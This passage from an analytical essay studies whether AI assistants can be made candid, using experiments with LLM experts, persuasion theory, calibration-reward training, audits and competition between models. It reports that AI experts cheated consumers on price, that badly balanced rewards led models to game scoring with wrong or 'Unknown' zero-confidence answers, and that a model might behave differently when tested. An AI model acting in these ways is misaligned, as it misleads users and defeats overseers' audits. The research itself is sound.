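Four consumers would have earned 6.4 in total by staying out, so without liability they lost money by dealing with the AI experts. They seem to have sensed this risk. With no institution, 66 per cent chose an expert when the experts were human, but only 44 to 50 per cent did when the experts were AI. Under liability, 77 or 78 per cent chose an expert in both cases.

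Verifiability failed because seeing a treatment doesn't reveal whether it was the right one. The AI experts in the table charged 4 for the cheap treatment and 7 for the expensive one, which made the cheap treatment more profitable, and they always gave it. After seeing data from human markets, they charged 4 and 8, so that both treatments were equally profitable. More consumers came, as the theory predicts, but the AI experts still gave everyone the cheap treatment, and consumers earned slightly less than before.

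Liability worked by ruling out unsolved problems, but it did not make the AI experts honest about prices. The experts earned a total of 12.4, more than their four customers combined.

Liability succeeded here partly because of the experiment's design. Experts could not break the rule, which is equivalent to catching every unsolved problem and never punishing a good treatment. They also could not turn customers away or use caveats to avoid liability, and they had no reason to because their diagnoses were perfect. The experiment therefore shows how much a perfectly enforced rule could achieve, but not whether a real one would produce defensive boilerplate. Erlei accepts that enforcement outside the laboratory is imperfect.

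A follow-up used a newer model and longer relationships. Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, had GPT-5.1 play both experts and consumers. In single-round markets, liability again brought every consumer in, whatever goal the experts had. Markets without liability then ran for 16 rounds, and Erlei and Meub compared them with the human markets that Dulleck and colleagues had studied in 2011. These figures show how much of the possible gain over staying out each market achieved:

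| Rules over 16 rounds | Humans | AI with no stated goal | AI told to maximise its own payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| No institution, anonymous experts | 13% | 47% | 50% |
| Verifiability, anonymous experts | 34% | 9% | 20% |
| No institution, identifiable experts | 14% | 78% | 19% |
| Verifiability, identifiable experts | 46% | 50% | 35% |

Verifiability helped people in both comparisons but hurt the AI markets in three of four. The AI consumers looked mainly at how low prices were, not at which treatment they made more profitable, so they kept returning to experts who cheated them. Being able to identify those experts did not reliably help either. Erlei and Meub did not run the longer markets with liability because liability had already solved the participation problem in a single round.

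### Disclosing what the AI is for

Erlei also tested a remedy that needs no finding of fault. Human experts could let the AI set prices and choose treatments on their behalf, and could pick one of four settings for it: maximise the expert's payoff, maximise the total payoff of expert and consumer, keep the two payoffs equal, or follow no stated goal. In some markets consumers saw the goal, and in others they saw only the prices and whether the expert had used the AI.

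With no institution, disclosing the chosen goals raised the share of consumers who entered the market from 66 to 80 per cent, and the share of possible income achieved from 52 to 74 per cent. This was a large part of the gain that liability achieved. It came from consumers' choice of AI. The share who chose an AI that served only the expert fell from 53 to 11 per cent, while the share who chose one that maximised the total payoff rose from 20 to 58 per cent. When every AI served only the expert, disclosure instead reduced the share who entered from 70 to 56 per cent. Under liability, disclosure made no significant difference to income.

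The consumers could rely on these disclosures because the experimenter made them. A company's own statement that its assistant puts users first is cheap talk, and Erlei suggests that regulation may be necessary to make such statements credible. Companies would have a reason to resist regulation, because with no institution, experts earned the most when the AI was selfish and consumers did not know it.

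A generous goal can also be expensive to keep. In the 16-round markets, the GPT-5.1 experts that aimed to maximise the total payoff rarely cheated, but with no institution they set prices so low that they lost money on average. A company losing money this way would have to raise its prices or change the goal, and its users would need a way to find out if it changed the goal.

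## Whether training rules and competition can secure candour

When an assistant's company gains every time the driver acts, the assistant's words cannot help her, because she knows it chooses them after seeing whether its answer is right. That changes if the company can bind itself in advance to a rule for what the assistant reports. Babichenko and colleagues call this power to commit the fundamental difference between cheap talk and Bayesian persuasion, the theory of how a sender influences a listener by choosing what information to release.

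### A sender bound to its own rule

In the standard example, from *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011), a prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge initially thinks the defendant is guilty with probability 0.3, and convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate but must by law report the full result. An investigation that always found the truth would convict 30 per cent of defendants. He does best with one that incriminates every guilty defendant and three-sevenths of the innocent ones. An incriminated defendant is then guilty with probability one-half, so the judge convicts, which happens 60 per cent of the time. Although she knows exactly how he designed the investigation, she reaches the right verdict 70 per cent of the time, the same as if she acquitted everyone.

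The same reasoning applies to the belt example, where the answer is right with probability 0.6 and the driver needs to be two-thirds sure before she acts. Suppose the company binds the assistant to mark every right answer as sound, along with a share *x* of the wrong ones. A marked answer is then right with probability 0.6/(0.6 + 0.4*x*), which is at least two-thirds as long as *x* is at most 0.75.

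| Reporting rule | Answers she acts on | Company's average gain | Driver's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not binding (cheap talk) | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Binding, marks only right answers | 60% | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Binding, chosen by the company | 90% | 0.9 | 0 |

Committing to a rule makes the assistant's words believable, but the company keeps the whole benefit if it also chooses the rule. The company in the sycophancy model was also bound to a rule that users knew, and it still distorted its answers. Even so, a company that cannot otherwise persuade anyone would rather accept a fully honest rule than none, since its payoff is 0.6 with the rule and 0 without it.

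### What training rewards

Training looks like a natural way to commit to a policy. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) points out that a company trains a model at great expense and then releases it with fixed weights, so its policy does not change from one conversation to the next. The policy depends on what the training rewarded.

Many tests give a model 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". If the model's best guess is right with probability *p*, guessing earns *p* on average and admitting ignorance earns nothing, so the model should always guess. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare this to students guessing on hard exam questions. They want to change the scoring of the benchmarks that already dominate leaderboards, because extra tests for hallucination would leave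 the incentive to guess in place. A later version of the argument appeared in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

They propose penalising wrong answers instead. A right answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*), where *t* is a threshold between 0 and 1. Answering then scores better on average than "I don't know" only when *p* is above *t*. With a threshold of two-thirds, a wrong answer loses 2, which gives the model exactly the driver's payoffs. A model trained this way would have the same incentives as the driver about when to answer. But the threshold has to suit the user, and someone with more to lose from a wrong answer needs a higher one.

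A proper scoring rule removes the need to choose a threshold by rewarding the model for stating its true probability. The best known is the squared-error score, or Brier score. The model states a confidence *q* and loses (1 − *q*)² if its answer is right and *q*² if it is wrong.

1. Its average loss is *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*².
2. Multiplying this out gives *p* − 2*pq* + *q*², which equals (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).
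3. The second term does not depend on *q*, and the first is zero only when *q* equals *p*. The model therefore does best by reporting its true probability.

If the true probability is 60 per cent, for example, a model's average loss is 0.24 if it outputs 60 per cent and 0.40 if it outputs 100 per cent.

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) added this score to the usual reward for accuracy. A model that reports its confidence honestly earns *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*² on average, so it still maximises its reward by giving the answer most likely to be right. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked evidence it needed. They then tested it on similar questions and on six other sets.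 In the table, calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that were right.

| Training | Accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error | AUROC, other sets | Calibration error, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Accuracy only | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Accuracy and squared error | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

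After accuracy-only training, the model's stated confidence was close to babbling: its AUROC was 0.50, no better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. The probabilities that the same model assigned to the words of its answers had an AUROC of 0.72, so they contained information about its reliability, but the reward did not encourage the model to report it. The combined reward recovered much of this information with almost no loss of accuracy.

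### Honest about a useless answer

The reward for correct answers must be balanced against the squared-error penalty on stated confidence. If the penalty counts double, a model that honestly reports its confidence *p* scores *p* − 2*p*(1 − *p*) on average, which is negative whenever *p* is below one-half. Its best policy on these hard questions is to give an answer it knows to be wrong and state a confidence of zero, which scores 0.

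Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, showed that this happens in practice. They trained a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 with various rewards, using questions like those of Damani and colleagues. These are the shares it answered correctly:

| Reward | Easy questions | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
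| Accuracy only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Accuracy and squared error | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Accuracy and doubled squared error | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Accuracy and logarithmic score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

The logarithmic score is also proper, but its penalty for a confident error has no limit, and honest reporting is advantageous only when *p* is above about 0.65. On one set of mathematics problems, both of the badly balanced rewards drove accuracy below 0.1 per cent, while on another the doubled penalty did hardly any harm. Some of the resulting models replied "Unknown" with a confidence of 0, which is perfectly calibrated but gives a user no more information than boilerplate.

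A well-balanced reward avoids this problem, but it still needs an answer key. Tan and colleagues note that mistakes in marking answers can carry over into the model's confidence, and many questions about timing belts have no key. Training on checkable questions may help with those that can't be checked. In the experiment by Damani and colleagues, calibration error on unfamiliar sets was less than half of what accuracy-only training produced, though seven times as high as on the familiar questions. The unfamiliar sets also had known answers, so the result is only indirect evidence about questions that nobody can mark.

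A model can hold a well-calibrated probability and still obscure it with caveats when it answers in prose, although Zyskind's rebuilt answers suggest that a simple template can make it clear. Training can also reward abstention too much. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* correctly argues that hallucinations are avoidable because a model can abstain when it is uncertain, but a model could also avoid them by abstaining on every question, including those it could answer correctly.

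### A rule that users cannot see

Suppose a company has trained its assistant to mark only right answers as sound. The driver cannot see the training reward or the model's weights, so she would treat this model the same as one that marks every answer as sound. If she acts on every marked answer, the company earns 0.6 per question from the honest model and 1 from the other. The company therefore does better to train the other model, and if she works this out, she ignores the marks. Although the model's policy is fixed, she is still in the cheap-talk game as long as she cannot observe it.

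Collina and colleagues assume that users know each assistant's policy from the product's name and from its past answers to them and other people. This is reasonable for a programmer who sees which programs run, but much less so for a driver who never learns whether the belt in her car was worn.

Companies also publish rules for how they intend their models to behave, such as Anthropic's constitution for Claude and OpenAI's Model Spec. Publishing a rule takes little more effort than sending any other message, so on its own a promise to be candid about uncertainty is also cheap talk. How informative the promise is depends on how likely the model is to follow it.

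Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2022), in *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, study this intermediate case. A sender announces a reporting rule, and with probability χ the rule determines the message. Otherwise the sender picks whatever message suits it, and the listener cannot tell which happened. In the belt example, suppose the company announces that it marks only right answers. Whenever it escapes the rule, it marks everything. The driver's average gain from acting on marked answers is then

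0.6 − 0.8(1 − χ)

which is 0.52 if she thinks the company keeps its promise nine times in ten, 0.2 if she thinks it does so half the time, and zero at one time in four. Below that she ignores the marks. A promise can therefore be useful well before it is fully credible.

The benefit can also disappear suddenly. In an example by Lipnowski and colleagues, a head of state wants a firm to invest and commissions a report on the economy from the central bank. If the bank resists political pressure with probability two-thirds, a fully revealing report can still persuade the firm to make a large investment. At any lower probability no report can, and the leader does best by conveying nothing. The firm earns more at two-thirds (1/3) than when the bank is certain to be independent (1/4), because a leader who is doubted has to reveal more to persuade the firm, when a vague report would be enough from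 one who is fully trusted. A company that people half trust might likewise have to be more candid than one they trust completely.

Audits and published tests can supply what the driver lacks. An auditor asks the assistant questions with known answers and counts how many of its wrong answers it marks as sound. In 100 questions like those in the example, about 40 answers would be wrong. An honest assistant would mark none of these as sound, and one following the company's preferred rule would mark about 30, so even a small audit could tell them apart. One audit can inform all users, including those who could never check an answer themselves. In a test of this kind by Sadi and colleagues, the five open models left most of their wrong answers unhedged, which would refute any claim that they reliably flag their errors.

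But an audit covers only the version of the model tested, which the company can replace within months. Its results are also misleading if the model behaves differently on questions that look like a test. Even a perfect audit confirms only that the assistant follows its rule, so the rule that gives the driver no information would pass. The auditor would help her more by publishing the share of wrong answers that the assistant marks as sound, because she could then work out whether a mark should change her mind.

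### Companies with opposing biases

Competition between companies might produce candour even if no single company can be relied on for it. Collina and colleagues give conditions under which a user who consults several biased assistants does as well as she would with one that fully shared her interests.

In the paper's example, a doctor uses AI models that recommend treatments. Each model favours good treatment but also favours its sponsor's drug. If every relevant manufacturer sponsors a model, these preferences for particular drugs cancel out, and the average of the models' payoffs equals the doctor's own. The general condition is that some weighted average of the companies' payoffs, with no negative weights, matches the user's payoff up to a constant. No individual company's interests need to be close to the user's. The proof supposes that the companies have reached an equilibrium in which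 the user does worse than she would with a perfectly aligned assistant.

1. Any one company could switch to the policy that a perfectly aligned assistant would use. She would then learn her best action and take it, whichever company had switched.
2. Since this is an equilibrium, no company gains by switching. Each company's payoff would therefore fall or stay the same.
3. The weighted average of their payoffs would then also fall or stay the same.
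4. But that average is the user's own payoff, apart from the constant, and her payoff would rise. The supposed equilibrium cannot exist.

If the weighted average misses her payoff by at most ε, she loses at most 2ε. The argument assumes that each assistant alone can tell her enough to identify her best action. Collina and colleagues drop that assumption in a version where she evaluates all the assistants and uses only the best one. In their simulations of that version, with up to six assistants, adding a second usually brought a large improvement.

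Consulting several assistants does not help in the same way if their companies ignore each other. In another of the paper's examples, a judge thinks guilt is twice as likely as innocence, and gets a payoff of 2 for a just verdict and 1 for an unjust one. Her payoff is the sum of the prosecutor's and the defence lawyer's, so the condition holds. Suppose each lawyer plans as if the judge will hear nobody else. The prosecutor reveals nothing, because the judge would convict anyway. The defence lawyer chooses evidence that clears every innocent defendant and half of the guilty ones, which leaves the judge barely willing to acquit. She averages 1.67, the same as if she had convicted everyone, although she would get 2 if she knew the truth.

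These companies care about what the user does. If companies instead care only about being chosen, the contest that Hörner and Onuchic analyse is a better model, and in it an informed speaker can safely tell the truth. They also warn about well-known brands. If the judge initially thinks that one speaker is probably the expert, but that speaker knows nothing, it sticks to moderate answers that she is likely to find plausible. An uninformed speaker with the weaker reputation does not limit itself in this way.

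### Checking one assistant against another

The guarantee from competition assumes companies commit to policies that users know. Atakan, Ekmekci and Renou (2021), in *Cross-verification and Persuasive Cheap Talk*, show that comparing two experts' reports can replace commitment. In their game, two experts with the same interests openly choose what to investigate, see the results privately, and report to a decision-maker. If both run the same investigation, honest reports must match. A mismatch shows someone has lied, though not who, and the decision-maker responds with an action that makes lying unprofitable for either expert.

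In the belt example, suppose two assistants apply the same test to an answer, and both companies gain 1 whenever the driver acts. She acts only if both assistants call the answer sound. An assistant that sees a bad result gains nothing by lying, because the other's honest report would contradict it and she would not act. The assistants can therefore report honestly without any commitment.

Her gain depends on the test. If it reveals exactly which answers are right, she gets the full 0.6. But the companies would prefer a test that also passes three-quarters of the wrong answers, which earns them 0.9 each and leaves her with nothing. Both outcomes are equilibria, and so is babbling. Atakan and colleagues' main theorem concerns the outcome the experts prefer. Cross-checking, like commitment, makes reports believable but doesn't ensure that they contain what the user needs.

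The order of questions matters too. Atakan and colleagues cite 2001 work by Vijay Krishna and John Morgan, in which perfectly informed experts can reveal the whole truth in equilibrium if they speak simultaneously, but not if they speak in turn. If a driver pastes the first assistant's answer into her question to the second, the second can agree with what it has seen, so its agreement is weaker evidence.

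### When assistants share errors or incentives

Two assistants must rely on the same evidence for a comparison of their answers to catch a lie, since honest reports would then match, but they must rely on different evidence for it to catch an honest mistake. Suppose two honest assistants each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 60 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Both are right with probability 0.36 and both wrong with probability 0.16, so an answer they agree on is right 69 per cent of the time. That is just enough for the driver to act, though she gains only 0.04 per question. If they repeat the same source half the time, an agreed answer is right only 63 per cent of the time, and she should ignore it. Agreement is stronger evidence when there are many possible wrong answers, because independent mistakes would then rarely coincide.

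Shared errors also weaken the case for competition. Collina and colleagues expect their condition to hold partly because companies aim at users' interests and err in different directions, so the errors average out. Their proof assumes that each assistant's errors are independent and centred on the user's true interests. With payoffs between 0 and 1, two actions and two possible truths, 254 assistants are enough to bring the average within 0.1 of the user's payoff with 95 per cent probability. Fewer may be enough, but only a handful of companies make the leading models. If those companies train on the same text and hire similar raters, their models share part of the error, and averaging over more assistants will not remove that part.

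Their experiments offer some support for this. In one, they gave a single model 100 differently worded instructions for rating films and compared its ratings with people's. The best weighted combination had a squared error about 75 per cent lower than the best individual version, but the simple average of all 100 did worse than the best individual version, as one would expect if the versions shared a bias. In another, which used nine language models and real answers to opinion surveys, weighted combinations again came closer to individual people's views than any single model did. Both experiments tested whether a suitable combination exists, not whether competing companies would give users better answers.

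Many assistants can also share habits of wording. All six systems in Zyskind's study, which came from two companies, often made new research questions sound partly answered, so a researcher who asked all six could easily have mistaken their agreement for confirmation.

Shared incentives are harder to overcome than shared errors. If every company gains 1 whenever the driver acts, every weighted average of their payoffs also rises by 1. Even with the most favourable constant, the best such average differs from her payoff by as much as 1.5. The guarantee then allows a loss of 3, the full difference between her best and worst outcomes, so it gives her no protection. The same holds for companies that all earn more the longer people keep talking. Competition might still give one company a reason to be more candid than the rest, but only if users can tell which one it is.
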